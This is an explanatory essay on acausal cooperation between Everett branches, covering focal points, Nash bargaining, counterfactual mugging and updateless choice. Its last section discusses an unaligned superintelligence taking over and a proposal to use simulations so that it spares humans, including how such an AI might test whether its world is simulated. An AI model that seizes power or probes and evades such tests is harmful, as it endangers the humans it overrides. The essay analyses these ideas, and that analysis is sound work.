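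The contrast is less sharp for people who have thought about the correlation. Someone in A who relies on ECL has to ask whether her decision is still correlated with B's once she has taken the correlation into account. If she has reasoned one step further than people in B, that step may itself make their decisions differ. She has to suppose that they took it too, and that they supposed the same about her. This is much like the trader's chain of predictions, although she can hope that people in B stop at the same point, since people in both branches learned to reason in the same schools.

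## How would they settle on the same terms without talking?

In the example so far, each group can only give or keep. Real civilisations would also have to decide how much to give. People in A might be willing to spend a tenth of their resources on what people in B value, while people in B think a quarter would be right. Many deals would suit both groups, but they can't negotiate over which one to choose.

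### Answers that stand out

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two hadn't agreed on a time or place. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He also asked people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner they couldn't talk to, and 36 said heads while 6 said tails. The popular answers were no better in themselves than the alternatives, but they stood out, and people picked what they expected others to pick. Economists call such an answer a *focal point* or Schelling point.

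Focal points depend on what people have in common. Schelling's respondents came from New Haven, Connecticut, where trains to New York run to Grand Central. Visitors from elsewhere might have chosen the Empire State Building. People in A and B inherited the same language, with the same idea of a fair share, and the same law, which may include an old rule for dividing property between heirs who can't agree. They also inherited the same mathematics, including a few well-known formulas for dividing a gain. Words and laws will change in the centuries after the toss, but a theorem will still be true, so a mathematical rule is probably the safest choice.

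But Schelling's respondents didn't care where they met, whereas people in A would prefer a different deal from people in B. The terms that stand out to each group may be the ones that suit it best.

### A bargain with numbers

Treutlein models ECL as a bargaining problem, although the players never negotiate. He thinks a rule supported by good arguments could serve as a focal point. His example has two players, who could be A and B.

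People in A have 10 units of resources and people in B have 5. Each unit spent on A's values, in either branch, is worth 1 to people in A. Spending on B's values has diminishing returns in each branch, where producing x units of value for people in B takes x²/2 units of resources. If each group serves only its own values, A gets 10 and B gets √10, or about 3.16.

Both branches can do better if people in A take over some of the work for B's values and people in B spend the resources they save on A's values. People in B have already done a lot for B's values, so doing a little more takes 3.16 units of resources per unit of value, while in A, where nobody has done anything for B's values, the first bit takes almost no resources. In the most efficient deals, both branches spend the same amount, s, on B's values. A then gets 15 − 2s and B gets 2√(2s).

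| Resources spent on B's values | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| No deal (0 in A, 5 in B) | 10 | 3.16 |
| 1.25 in each branch | 12.5 | 3.16 |
| 1.85 in each branch | 11.3 | 3.84 |
| 2.5 in each branch | 10 | 4.47 |

Any value of s between 1.25 and 2.5 makes both groups better off. The most obvious focal point may be for each group to spend half its resources on each set of values, but that would not make both better off, because A would get only 7.5.

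In 1950, John Nash proposed that the two sides in such cases choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains. Here the product is (5 − 2s)(2√(2s) − √10), which is greatest when s is about 1.85. People in A spend 1.85 units on B's values, and people in B spend 3.15 units on A's. A gains 1.31 and B gains 0.68.

Nash's rule follows from a few principles. The players shouldn't settle on a deal if another available deal would be better for both. It shouldn't matter which player we call the first. Ruling out deals that the players wouldn't have chosen anyway shouldn't change the result, and neither should measuring one side's value in different units. The last principle helps here because there is no obvious scale for comparing one group's forests with the other group's cathedrals.

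Oesterheld had suggested another approach: scale each agent's utility to have the same variance, then have everyone maximise the sum. Treutlein agrees that everyone should maximise the same weighted sum, because agents who use different weights generally leave some gains unclaimed. But he shows that choosing the weights by variance can leave someone worse off than they would be without the compromise. In his example, one player gets −1 instead of 0, so that player has no reason to take part.

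Another bargaining rule, proposed by Kalai and Smorodinsky in 1975, makes each side's gain proportional to the most it could have gained. Treutlein considers Nash's rule the more likely focal point because it has simpler axioms and more support from models of actual bargaining. He also notes that Google Scholar finds more than ten times as many papers on Nash's rule, though he admits that this may be because Nash was famous and published first. That possibility weakens the argument from popularity if the partners live in a distant galaxy and have never heard of Nash. It hardly matters for two branches that inherited the same economics textbooks, because whatever made the rule famous before the toss is part of the history they share.

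Both groups can still gain if they aim for different deals. If each acts on the deal in the table that suits it best, people in A spend 1.25 on B's values and people in B spend 2.5 on A's. A then gets 11.25 and B gets 3.82. The risk is greater when returns don't diminish. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players aim for an outcome where each gains 1, but there are many ways to divide the work. They choose incompatible ones, and one player gains 2.5 while the other loses 0.5.

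### Partners whose values are unknown

The bargain above assumes that each group knows what the other wants and what it can do. Treutlein's full model drops this assumption. Each civilisation has a *type*, made up of its values and opportunities. All civilisations start with the same probabilities for the possible types. Each then learns its own type and updates its beliefs about the others' types. The model, including the starting probabilities, is common knowledge.

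He also assumes that the value a civilisation receives is a sum of separate contributions from all the civilisations. This excludes anyone who cares about, say, the average happiness of the whole universe. If there are n civilisations, the expected value for one of type t is

u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t),

where u(t′, t) is the value that a civilisation of type t′ produces for one of type t, p(t′ | t) is the probability that a civilisation of type t assigns to another one being of type t′, and the sum runs over all types.

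When n is large, what a civilisation does for itself hardly matters. It loses from a compromise mainly because all the other civilisations with the same values will compromise too. A deal is worthwhile if the expected help from other types outweighs this loss, so a deal is less attractive the more common a civilisation thinks its own values are.

How fast the gains shrink depends on how fast returns diminish. The figures below come from Treutlein's formulas for two equally common types under Nash's rule. In one case, value grows with the square root of the resources spent. In the other, it grows with their logarithm, and each civilisation has a billion units to spend.

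| Probability that another civilisation shares one's values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, the gains from trade nearly vanish once each type thinks that most others share its values. With logarithmic returns, giving up half of one's resources reduces utility very little, so trade remains worthwhile at higher levels of shared values. Doubting that the other types accept the argument for ECL has the same effect as thinking that those types are rarer.

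### Choices that depend on each other

Nash's rule gives both groups something to aim for, but it doesn't explain why either would stick to it. In an ordinary equilibrium, where each player takes the others' actions as given, every civilisation in Treutlein's model serves only its own values. He therefore uses a different kind of equilibrium, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn first proposed in 2003.

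In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) assumes that each player judges her actions as an evidential decision theorist would. A *dependency equilibrium* is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which each action a player might take has at least as high an expected payoff, given that she takes it, as any alternative.

Suppose people in A and people in B are certain to make the same choice, and the probability is 0.99 that both give and 0.01 that both keep. If people in A give, they expect 2, and if they keep, they expect 0. Giving is better, so they shouldn't keep even 1 per cent of the time. As the 0.01 shrinks towards zero, the limit is a dependency equilibrium in which both groups are certain to give. The definition uses a limit because we can't calculate the probability of B's choice given that A keeps if the probability that A keeps is zero.

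In other equilibria, each group might either give or keep. The two options must then be equally good, which in our example requires a correlation of exactly one third.

Spohn had put the idea aside years earlier. He doubted that it made sense because it seemed to require each player's choice to cause the other's. He later concluded that the choices could have a common cause instead. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus give the example of the two criminals in the original prisoner's dilemma story. The two had time to form linked expectations about each other during a long career of joint crimes, and they need not abandon those expectations when the police put them in separate cells.

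Unlike civilisations in different galaxies, A and B have this kind of past, which gives them an advantage. They lose the advantage if they learn too much about that past, as with the account books.

Spohn and colleagues also show that the players don't need common knowledge. It is enough if everyone knows the game, how the players' expectations are linked, and that each player maximises her expected payoff on that basis, and if everyone knows that everyone knows these things.

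There are too many dependency equilibria to single out one deal. Spohn proved that, with two players, any definite combination of actions is a dependency equilibrium if both players do at least as well as in an ordinary equilibrium. Treutlein extended the result to many players of unknown types. Every deal in the table of resources therefore qualifies, and so does making no deal.

The proof assumes that if a player departed from the deal, the others would turn out to be serving only their own values. But if people in A spent 1.80 units on B's values instead of 1.85, it would be strange for them to conclude from such a small departure that people in B were spending nothing on A's. Treutlein considers it psychologically plausible that someone who chooses Nash's deal should expect others to choose it too, but he lists a rigorous justification among the open problems.

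### When a third branch joins

A deal between two branches only has to be better for both than no deal, but if there are three branches, two of them might do better by leaving out the third.

In an example adapted from Treutlein, branches A, B and C each get 3 if none of them cooperates. A and B can get 5 each by helping only each other. They can also help C at little loss to themselves, but C can do little for them. If all three cooperate, Nash's rule gives A and B 4.33 each and C 5.67, so A and B would rather cooperate without C.

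Treutlein proves that there is always a stable deal, one that no group of players can improve on by themselves, provided contributions simply add up and players outside the group don't carry out threats. In this example, 5 each for A and B and 3 for C is stable. But a stable deal can leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In another example, C gets 15 if A and B pursue separate goals, but only 5 if they pursue a goal they share and C doesn't.

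This makes it unclear what "no deal" means for C. Nash's rule measures gains from the no-deal outcome, so the players have to agree on that outcome too. It could even result from threats, and Treutlein shows that one player may then get less than if nobody had cooperated. He doubts that threats matter much in ECL, because nobody can make one explicitly.

### Starting from the same probabilities

Nash's rule multiplies the gains each side expects, so people in A need to know what people in B believe. Suppose people in A are certain that both branches exist, but people in B think there is only an 80 per cent chance that A does. The product of the expected gains is now greatest if people in A spend 1.56 units on B's values and people in B spend 2.57 on A's. If people in A don't know about this doubt, they will still spend 1.85 and will gain 0.72 instead of the 1.31 they expected.

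Treutlein avoids this problem by assuming a *common prior*, which means that everyone starts from the same probability distribution and updates it on their own information. They can then disagree only because they know different things. If people in A know what people in B have learned, they can work out what people in B believe. Treutlein calls the assumption unrealistic for ECL among humans.

Settling on the same terms looks more realistic for two branches, because both groups started from the beliefs about the future that their shared ancestors held on the day of the toss. Everything either group has learned since then has added to those beliefs. People in A could try to reconstruct the old beliefs from the archives and then ask how B's history would have changed them.

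Stephen Morris defended differing priors in a 1995 article on the common prior assumption. He argued that the usual account of rationality doesn't require people with the same information to have the same beliefs, any more than it requires them to have the same tastes. Evidence may eventually bring their beliefs together, but only on questions where there is enough of it, and people in A and B will never get any evidence about each other's choices.

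Faruk Gul raised another objection in 1998. In most models, the moment before anyone had private information is imaginary, a device for describing what people now believe about each other's beliefs. Gul saw no good reason to insist that everyone's beliefs at that moment were the same.

Gul's objection mostly doesn't apply to A and B, because they really had a common past. But the ancestors were millions of people who disagreed with one another, so there was no single set of beliefs to inherit. They also couldn't have assigned probabilities to ideas nobody had thought of yet. If people in B have since adopted a new religion or a new physics, the ancestors' beliefs may not determine what people in B should now think.

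In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Robin Hanson argues that people can rationally keep different priors only if they also disagree about where those priors came from. Suppose the toss put a cheerful party in power in A and a gloomy one in B, and each taught its children to share its outlook. People in A now think civilisations usually keep their promises, and people in B think they usually don't. But people in A know that they would have been gloomy if they had grown up in B, and that the coin had nothing to do with how often civilisations keep promises. They therefore have no reason to trust their own prior more than B's.

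One can reject Hanson's condition on rational priors without breaking any ordinary rule of probability. Even if he is right, his argument is about what people in A and B ought to believe, while people in A have to predict what people in B actually believe. A gloomy upbringing may affect the beliefs of people who have read Hanson just as much as it affects anyone else's.

### A procedure that both can follow

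The two groups might not need to know so much about each other. Some participants in online discussions of acausal trade suggest that both sides follow a procedure, which they call an *adjudicator*, that is much simpler than either side. It takes whatever the two sides already know about each other and works out what each should do. People in A and B then only have to run the procedure, rather than predict each other.

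The ancestors could have put a procedure for setting the terms in the charter. It might require both branches to take the resources and values recorded in the last census before the toss, apply Nash's rule and carry out their part of the result. Every input is in both archives, so both groups get the same answer. That answer will be out of date in the same way in both branches, because the procedure ignores everything that happened after the toss.

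The groups should commit to the procedure before they know its result. Otherwise, people in A would be tempted to look for one with a more favourable result, and people in B might do the same.

An adjudicator can give both groups the same instructions, but it can't make them obey. Deciding whether to obey is another prisoner's dilemma, so people in A still need some reason to think that their obedience is evidence of obedience in B. The groups also have to choose the same adjudicator, which is easy if the charter contains only one. Otherwise, they need a focal point again.

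### Norms that anyone could work out

A more ambitious proposal is that, if there are very many civilisations, each could work out which norms almost all of them would accept and follow those, rather than reasoning about particular partners. Supporters think moral philosophers have been doing something similar for centuries. Their main example of such a norm is respect for boundaries. Cells have membranes, people have skin and countries have borders, so nearly any civilisation might arrive at the rule that one should ask before entering.

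This reasoning looks circular, since each civilisation follows a norm only because it expects others to follow it for the same reason. A relative of Löb's theorem called Payor's lemma shows that such a circle can be harmless. Let x be the claim that everyone follows the norm. Suppose everyone will follow it if they can prove the statement "if x is provable, then x is true". The lemma shows that x is then provable:

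1. If x is true, then "if x is provable, then x is true" is also true, as a matter of simple logic.
2. So if x is provable, that statement is provable too.
3. By assumption, if that statement is provable, then x is true.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if x is provable, then x is true.
5. We have just proved the statement, so it is provable.
6. By the assumption again, x is true.

The lemma's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that agents are already disposed to follow the norm on these terms, and the lemma gives other agents no reason to adopt that disposition. Even supporters accept that people often break such norms and that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey them. It is also hard to tell whether a norm would appeal to most civilisations or only to people brought up like us.

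If the proposal is right, a shared past matters less, because civilisations without one could work out the same norms. But such general norms settle very little. Both branches might agree that one should respect boundaries and help others when doing so takes few resources, but people in A would still not know whether to spend 1.25 or 2.5 units on B's values.

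## Why would an agent pay for a branch that is not its own?

Under any agreement between people in A and people in B, someone in A eventually has to give up resources to benefit a branch she will never see. The easiest way to make sure she does is to make the commitment before the toss.

### A pact among the ancestors

Suppose the ancestors belong to two parties. One loves forests and will win in A, and the other loves cathedrals and will win in B. Before the toss, they can pass a law, which nobody will be able to repeal, that makes the winning party give up 1 unit of what it values to produce 3 units of what the losing party values. The forest party loses 1 unit if the coin lands heads and gains 3 if it lands tails, so its expected gain is ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1. The cathedral party expects the same gain, so both should vote for the law.

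This is ordinary insurance. The law causes what happens in either branch, so even a causal decision theorist can support it. The two parties don't need Everett to be right, because the sum is the same whether each ½ is a probability or a share of reality.

Such a pact covers only branches that split off after it was made. If branch C split off a century before the vote, the ancestors of A and B cannot pass a law that affects it. A causal theorist therefore has no reason to include C, although an evidential theorist might.

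Now suppose nobody thought of such a law in time. People in A can see from the archives that both parties would have voted for it if anyone had proposed it. Should they act as if it had passed?

### A hundred dollars for nothing

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) turns this question into a puzzle about money. Omega, a being who never lies and can predict what you would do, tells you it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Nothing else depends on your answer, and you will never meet Omega again.

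Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party for refusing to pay. But you first hear of the game after the coin has landed, when paying only loses you $100.

Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches, so almost nobody gets the $10,000. Without this stipulation, paying might seem worthwhile if the coin were a quantum device and Everett was right, because somebody very like you would get the money in another branch.

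According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both causal and evidential decision theorists should refuse to pay. The causal theorist sees that paying has no good effects. The evidential theorist already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying is evidence only that she is $100 poorer. Both might pay if Omega came back regularly, because a reputation for paying would earn them money in later rounds.

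One reader of Nesov's post gave a more familiar version. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left, one of which must win. You aren't there, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Most people would probably pay him. But as other readers pointed out, you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and you may want him to do the same again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the prize if he had expected you not to repay him, whereas Omega's offer depends entirely on what you would do.

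Causal decision theorists may be able to justify paying Omega. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) start from Newcomb's problem, where the predictor might work by simulating the player. A player who thinks she may be the simulation has a causal reason to leave the visible $1,000 behind, because if she is, doing so makes the predictor fill the closed box. They then look for reasonable beliefs about one's own location that would have the same effect in similar problems.

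To apply the idea to Nesov's game, suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega simulates you being told that it landed tails. If you hear "tails", you are equally likely to be the real person on tails or the simulated one on heads. Paying costs the real person $100 in the first case and earns them $10,000 in the second, so it is worth $4,950 on average, the same as agreeing to pay before the toss. This argument works only if Omega uses simulations and the simulated person cares about the real one's money. It doesn't apply to people in A unless people in B are simulating them.

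### Paying on both sides of the coin

A variant of the game makes it much harder to defend refusing to pay Omega on the grounds that you care only about what actually happens. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* describes this variant, which Leong and a forum member called Cousin_It invented independently. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks for $100 whichever way it landed. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

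| Your policy | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | gain $9,900 | gain $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | lose $100 | gain $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | gain $10,000 | lose $100 |
| Never pay | no change | no change |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the person you are on heads and the person you would have been on tails. Whatever you would do on tails, refusing on heads leaves you $100 better off. But people who always pay end up with $9,900 however the coin falls, while people who never pay get nothing.

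A person who pays after seeing tails in Nesov's game ends up poorer in the real world, and can justify paying only by the money she might have had. In Leong's game the payer ends up richer in the real world, so even someone who cares only about the real world can lose by ignoring what she would have done in another one.

Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If its predictions are right with probability a, always paying is worth $10,000a − $100 and never paying is worth $10,000(1 − a), so paying is better once a exceeds 50.5 per cent. Leong thinks that a decision theory that fails with perfect predictors probably has deeper faults.

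Critics in the online discussion argued that an evidential theorist can consistently pay in Leong's game and refuse in Nesov's. If she has seen heads in Leong's game, she can pay because her choice is evidence about what she would have done on tails, and so about whether Omega will pay her. She is helping herself, as the player in Newcomb's problem does. In Nesov's game, she gets nothing for paying once she has seen tails.

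A defender of Leong's example accepted this but suggested raising the price on tails to $200. The situations would then differ, and paying in one might not imply paying in the other. This hardly matters to an evidential theorist, who needs a correlation of only 1 per cent between the two choices to justify paying $100 for $10,000, and 2 per cent to justify paying $200. Twins who play in a green room and a blue room also face different situations, but nobody expects the colour of the walls to affect whether they cooperate.

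People in A may be playing either game. If both branches exist, giving can be evidence of a real gain, as in Leong's game. If the toss had only one outcome, they are like someone who has seen tails in Nesov's game. In either case, there is no Omega to check what people in A would do and reward them for it in B, so any link between the choices in A and B has to come from the resemblance between the people who make them.

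### Choosing without updating

*Updateless* choice, which Wei Dai proposed in a 2009 post called *Towards a New Decision Theory*, recommends paying in both games. An updateless agent calculates the expected value of every policy using the probabilities she had before she learned how the coin landed. A policy is a complete plan for what to do in each situation she might face. She then does what the best policy prescribes for the situation she is actually in.

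The agent can act on what she observes. For example, her policy can be to take an umbrella when it rains and leave it at home when it doesn't. But even after seeing rain, she still cares how that policy would have worked out if it had been sunny.

In Leong's game, the expected value is $9,900 for always paying, $4,950 for paying on only one side, and $0 for never paying. In Nesov's game, paying has an expected value of $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays in both games.

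If people in A and B choose updatelessly, they don't need to know whether Everett was right. From the standpoint of the branch point, each result has a probability of one half, so people in A halve both what they would give up and what they could expect from B. The correlation therefore has to exceed one third, just as it does for an evidential theorist who is sure that B exists. An evidential theorist who thinks B has only an even chance of existing needs twice that correlation, but the threshold for an updateless agent stays at one third even if she is certain that B doesn't exist. She still needs some correlation, because her policy helps the forests in B only if people there would have followed it too.

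### Which facts should she set aside?

The value of $4,950 depends on giving heads and tails a probability of one half each. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) is about where those probabilities come from. By the time you hear of Omega's game, the coin has landed and the probability of tails is 1. There was never a moment when you knew about the game but not the result, so you have to construct one.

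The branch point seems the natural choice for people in A, but it is ambiguous. Suppose the ancestors believed the coin was fair, and scholars in A later prove that it was weighted and had a 90 per cent chance of landing heads. Suppose also that people in A are sure people in B would have made the same choice. If people in A reason from what the ancestors believed, the policy of giving is worth 1 to them, so they should give. If they set aside only the result and keep what they have learned about the coin, the policy is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6, so they should keep. Both calculations go back to the branch point, so people in A need some other reason to choose between them.

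People in A could also reason from the viewpoint of their ancestors a century before the toss, some of whom might have wanted a pact that covered branch C as well. People in A would then owe something to C too. They could equally reason from a date after the toss, and then they would owe B nothing. There are infinitely many positions between an agent who never updates and one who always does, and which branches are worth paying for depends on the position.

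Readers of Nesov's post ran into this problem when one of them invented No-mega, who gives you $10,000 if you would have *refused* Omega. Let n be the probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − n), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × n, so you should pay only if n is less than about one third. If you ignore only how the coin landed, you should pay. If you also ignore that you have met Omega, you may think the two are equally likely, and then you should refuse.

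One critic argued that nothing justifies stopping there. To be consistent, the agent should either ignore both her meeting with Omega and the coin landing tails, or use both. Defenders replied that once Omega has appeared, the agent has good evidence that it exists and none that No-mega does. This is a sensible claim about evidence, but it relies on updating and doesn't explain why the agent should update on Omega and not on the coin.

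The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a more basic objection to judging acts by the policies they belong to. In his example, Stormy knows about Donald's indiscretion and considers blackmailing him. If he refused to pay and revealed the blackmail, his indiscretion would also become public, and both would suffer. She knows that paying would be better for him, so she has reason to blackmail him. If she knew that he would reveal the blackmail regardless, she would leave him alone. So Donald would be better off if he were known to be irrational, and decision theorists have long accepted that such cases exist. Functional decision theorists say instead that refusing is rational. Schwarz considers such recommendations insane, since a person already facing a blackmailer should surely do what is best for him now.

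By the same argument, it might have been good for people in A to be the kind of people who give, yet irrational for them to give once they know that the coin landed heads. A supporter of updateless choice would reply that people who reason this way predictably do worse, as in Leong's game. But in Leong's game, real people benefit from their policy. If only A exists, nobody real in A benefits from a policy of giving, so the reply has much less force.

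### Setting aside arithmetic

A coin that landed heads could have landed tails, so you can imagine a world in which it did and ask what you should have planned for that world. Suppose Omega instead uses the millionth digit of pi, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. Before you calculate the digit, you may give odd and even a probability of one half each. If you then find that it is odd, you know that it is odd in every possible world, so the $10,000 was never available in any of them.

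An agent who sets aside facts of this kind also has to decide how much of her own thinking to ignore, because she learns these facts by thinking but also needs to think to choose a policy. If she works out the digit too early and lets it influence her, she may reject a policy she would otherwise have wanted. Time to think can therefore leave her worse off, as the account books did for people in A.

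Nate Soares, co-author of *Functional Decision Theory*, suggests treating the problem as a purchase. Omega offers to pay you if your decision doesn't depend on a certain fact, even if you know it. You should accept if the payment is worth more than being able to use the fact. You may well accept for a distant digit of pi, which has hardly any other use, but you should decline for a fact closely connected to your ability to reason. Soares admits that nobody has a full account of how to do this, including how to tell which logical facts a piece of reasoning depends on.

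A fair coin toss is about the easiest case for people in A. If the branches had split because people in B made a reasoning mistake that people in A avoided, people in A would have to choose a policy without relying on the fact that they reason better, which is much harder to make sense of.

### Promises to be kept by somebody else

The most direct debate about whether any of this could motivate real people took place under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024). David Matolcsi proposes that if humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, it should spend a little of its wealth on rewarding AIs that spare humans, to benefit people in less fortunate branches. He wants to commit to this now, while he fears for his friends and their children and the price seems trivial. A million years after a happy outcome, nobody he loves would be in danger, and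 ten planets might seem like a lot to pay.

The commenter Buck advised Matolcsi to promise only to think carefully about the idea later. Matolcsi worried that his later self, thinking carefully with nothing at stake, would conclude that the planets could do more good elsewhere. He suggested promising to go ahead unless serious new drawbacks appeared or the trade-off turned out very different from how it looked in 2024.

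Wei Dai doubted that this would be a commitment at all, since nothing anyone can do today would bind people after such a transformation. He compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult will just ignore. Ben Pace, another commenter, had known a few adults who kept such promises to their younger selves, but agreed that this was unusual.

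Matolcsi thought the example supported him, because the adult would usually pay if the child had asked for only one hundred-millionth of the fortune, which is $10 for someone with a billion dollars. Dai answered that people today care little about such a sum because extra money matters less to them the more they have. Future people who want to fill the universe with good things might value the last planet as much as the first, so the same fraction would be a real loss to them. He also saw no reason for them to feel they owed their former selves anything.

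Anthony DiGiovanni then asked Dai why he expected his later self to stick to updateless choice when it went against that self's interests. Dai replied that he no longer fully endorsed the theory. He still preferred it to any other specific proposal, but it had many open problems, and somebody might find a better theory. If his later self followed it, he would do so because he believed it was right, not because of an earlier promise. Dai was even less willing to see anyone build the theory into AI systems, which might then never abandon it.

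DiGiovanni himself cares only about the real world. He thinks people usually justify acting for the sake of worlds that don't exist by saying that a rational person's choices must be consistent over time, and he sees no independent reason to accept that requirement. Dai found this puzzling. If you care only about the real world, your later self wants the same thing as you and knows more about which world is real, so you would seem to have no reason to overrule him.

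DiGiovanni answered with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her when they get there. He wants her to predict that he will pay, but once they reach town he would be better off keeping the money. His incentives change even though his concern for the real world stays the same.

Soares would pay the driver, and he doesn't think he needs a prior commitment to do so. When he imagines refusing at the cash machine, he imagines dying in the desert, because a driver who could predict his refusal would have left him there. He thinks an agent who evaluates counterfactuals correctly does the right thing in any situation, without asking what she would have promised. He expects capable civilisations to pay to rescue unlucky branches for the same reason, because their counterfactuals don't indicate which branch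 is real.

The hitchhiker is the easier case for Soares. If the driver's predictions are reliable, a man who wouldn't pay never reaches the cash machine, so refusing once he is there contradicts what he can see around him. There is no such contradiction when someone refuses to pay Omega after the coin lands tails. She keeps her $100, and the only loss is in a world where the coin landed heads. To count that loss against her, Soares has to say that worlds matter whether or not they are real, which DiGiovanni denies.

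People in A would face the same disagreement only if B might not exist. If they knew that both branches were real, DiGiovanni could care about B without giving up any of his beliefs, and would then ask how closely the two choices are correlated. If they knew that B never happened, only someone who reasoned like Soares, or who followed Dai's theory more closely than Dai now does, would still see a reason to give.

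## Could a branch where humanity survives bargain for one where it does not?

Suppose the ancestors build a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, and the coin toss decides its goals. In A, it shares their values, and their descendants settle much of the universe. In B, it has different goals and takes over. The usual example of such an *unaligned* AI is a paperclip maximiser, which would turn the Earth into paperclips to make as many as possible.

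People in A would like the people in B to live, and the AI in B would like more paperclips, wherever they are. So people in A could make paperclips in return for the AI sparing the people in B. Matolcsi wanted to hold his future self to this trade. The AI may not reason much like people do, so the two sides have to rely on predicting each other instead of on reasoning alike.

### Earlier versions

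An AI might spare people if it suspected that it was in a simulation whose makers would reward it for doing so. Matolcsi traces this idea to Rolf Nelson, who raised it on the SL4 message board in 2007. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly mentions it as *anthropic capture*.

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (2022) argued against several versions. In one, people train a young AI in a series of simulations so that it never knows when it has reached the real world. Soares thinks it would know, because the real world contains far more computing power than people today could simulate. The AI could test this by setting itself problems that take enormous computation to solve but have answers that are easy to check.

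In another version, people ask the AI for half the universe and promise to use some of it to simulate and reward copies of the AI. If the reward is 1 per cent of the universe, the AI gets 51 per cent by agreeing and 100 per cent by refusing. In a harsher version, people punish the copies that refuse. Soares replies that a sensible agent ignores threats, because giving in invites more.

Matolcsi accepts all this but thinks it doesn't apply to his own version. His simulators are people in A, who have the resources of many galaxies. They ask for one planet and give more than one in return, using resources that the AI in B never controlled. They also don't punish anyone. Writers on AI takeover were still linking to his post in February 2026.

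### Ten planets for one

The plan has four steps:

1. People in A simulate many civilisations that are about to build a powerful AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over and hasn't yet built anything much cleverer. If computers can't manage this, people in A can use real planets under a fake sky.
2. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, people in A watch what it does. To pass, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, and then rewrite its own code so that it will leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years.
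3. It must do this before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that starts by testing its world fails.
4. An AI that passes gets 10 planets in the real universe. One that fails gets, at best, a computer to run on.

The AI in B is not in a simulation, but it can't be sure of that when it has to decide.

| | If its world is a simulation | If its world is real |
|---|---|---|
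| **AI spares the humans** | gains 10 planets | loses 1 planet |
| **AI does not** | gains nothing | no change |

Suppose an AI assigns probability q to its world being one of A's simulations. If it values every planet equally, it should spare the humans when 10q is greater than 1 − q, that is, when q is greater than one eleventh. Matolcsi gives an example in which civilisations survive in half of all branches and each survivor runs two simulations. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so q is two thirds, and sparing the humans gains the AI about 6.3 planets on average.

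Once the AI has bound itself, it can conquer the rest of the universe. As it expands, it will find it less likely that anyone would simulate so much, but by then it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

The number of planets the AI receives depends on how well it behaves. Matolcsi would deduct something for each person it killed while taking over, but he would still give it 2 planets if it left some people permanently alive and free, or if it killed everybody but kept them running as conscious computer copies. Improving life on Earth in ways the inhabitants didn't mind would earn it 10 more. If an AI wanted something cruel, people in A would look for a substitute it liked as much. For example, an AI whose main goal was fox-hunting might accept 30 planets of robot foxes instead of 10 with real ones.

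### What a year costs

Matolcsi made up the figure of 10 planets, and he thinks the AI may lose far more than one planet by sparing people. The fastest way to start settling the universe might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would leave it uninhabitable. If the AI has to build its factories on Mars instead, it will set out later.

Galaxies are always drifting beyond the reach of anyone starting from Earth. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three more out of reach, or one five-billionth of the reachable universe. Expanding alien civilisations might also claim territory while the AI waits. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, since they would otherwise have arrived by now. He concludes that the AI loses at most one part in 100 million of what it could have reached by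 waiting a year.

He would therefore offer about one part in 10 million, again ten times the loss. If the survivors divided the universe equally among the 8 billion people alive today, 80 of them would own one part in 100 million. A few hundred enthusiasts would therefore own well over what is needed to compensate for a year's delay, provided that humanity survives in a reasonable fraction of branches.

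This estimate assumes that nothing threatens the AI while it waits. The commenter habryka pointed out that the extra year gives somebody time to build a rival AI. Matolcsi agrees that the plan gives people little protection during the takeover. An AI racing against rivals might use weapons of mass destruction, because it gains far more from a better chance of winning the universe than it loses by giving up part of a 10-planet reward.

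### What the common past is for

People in A don't know what the AI in B wants. In the comments on his 2022 post, Soares argued that survivors would have trouble working out what had killed their counterparts. One AI might make paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors would have to deal with all of them.

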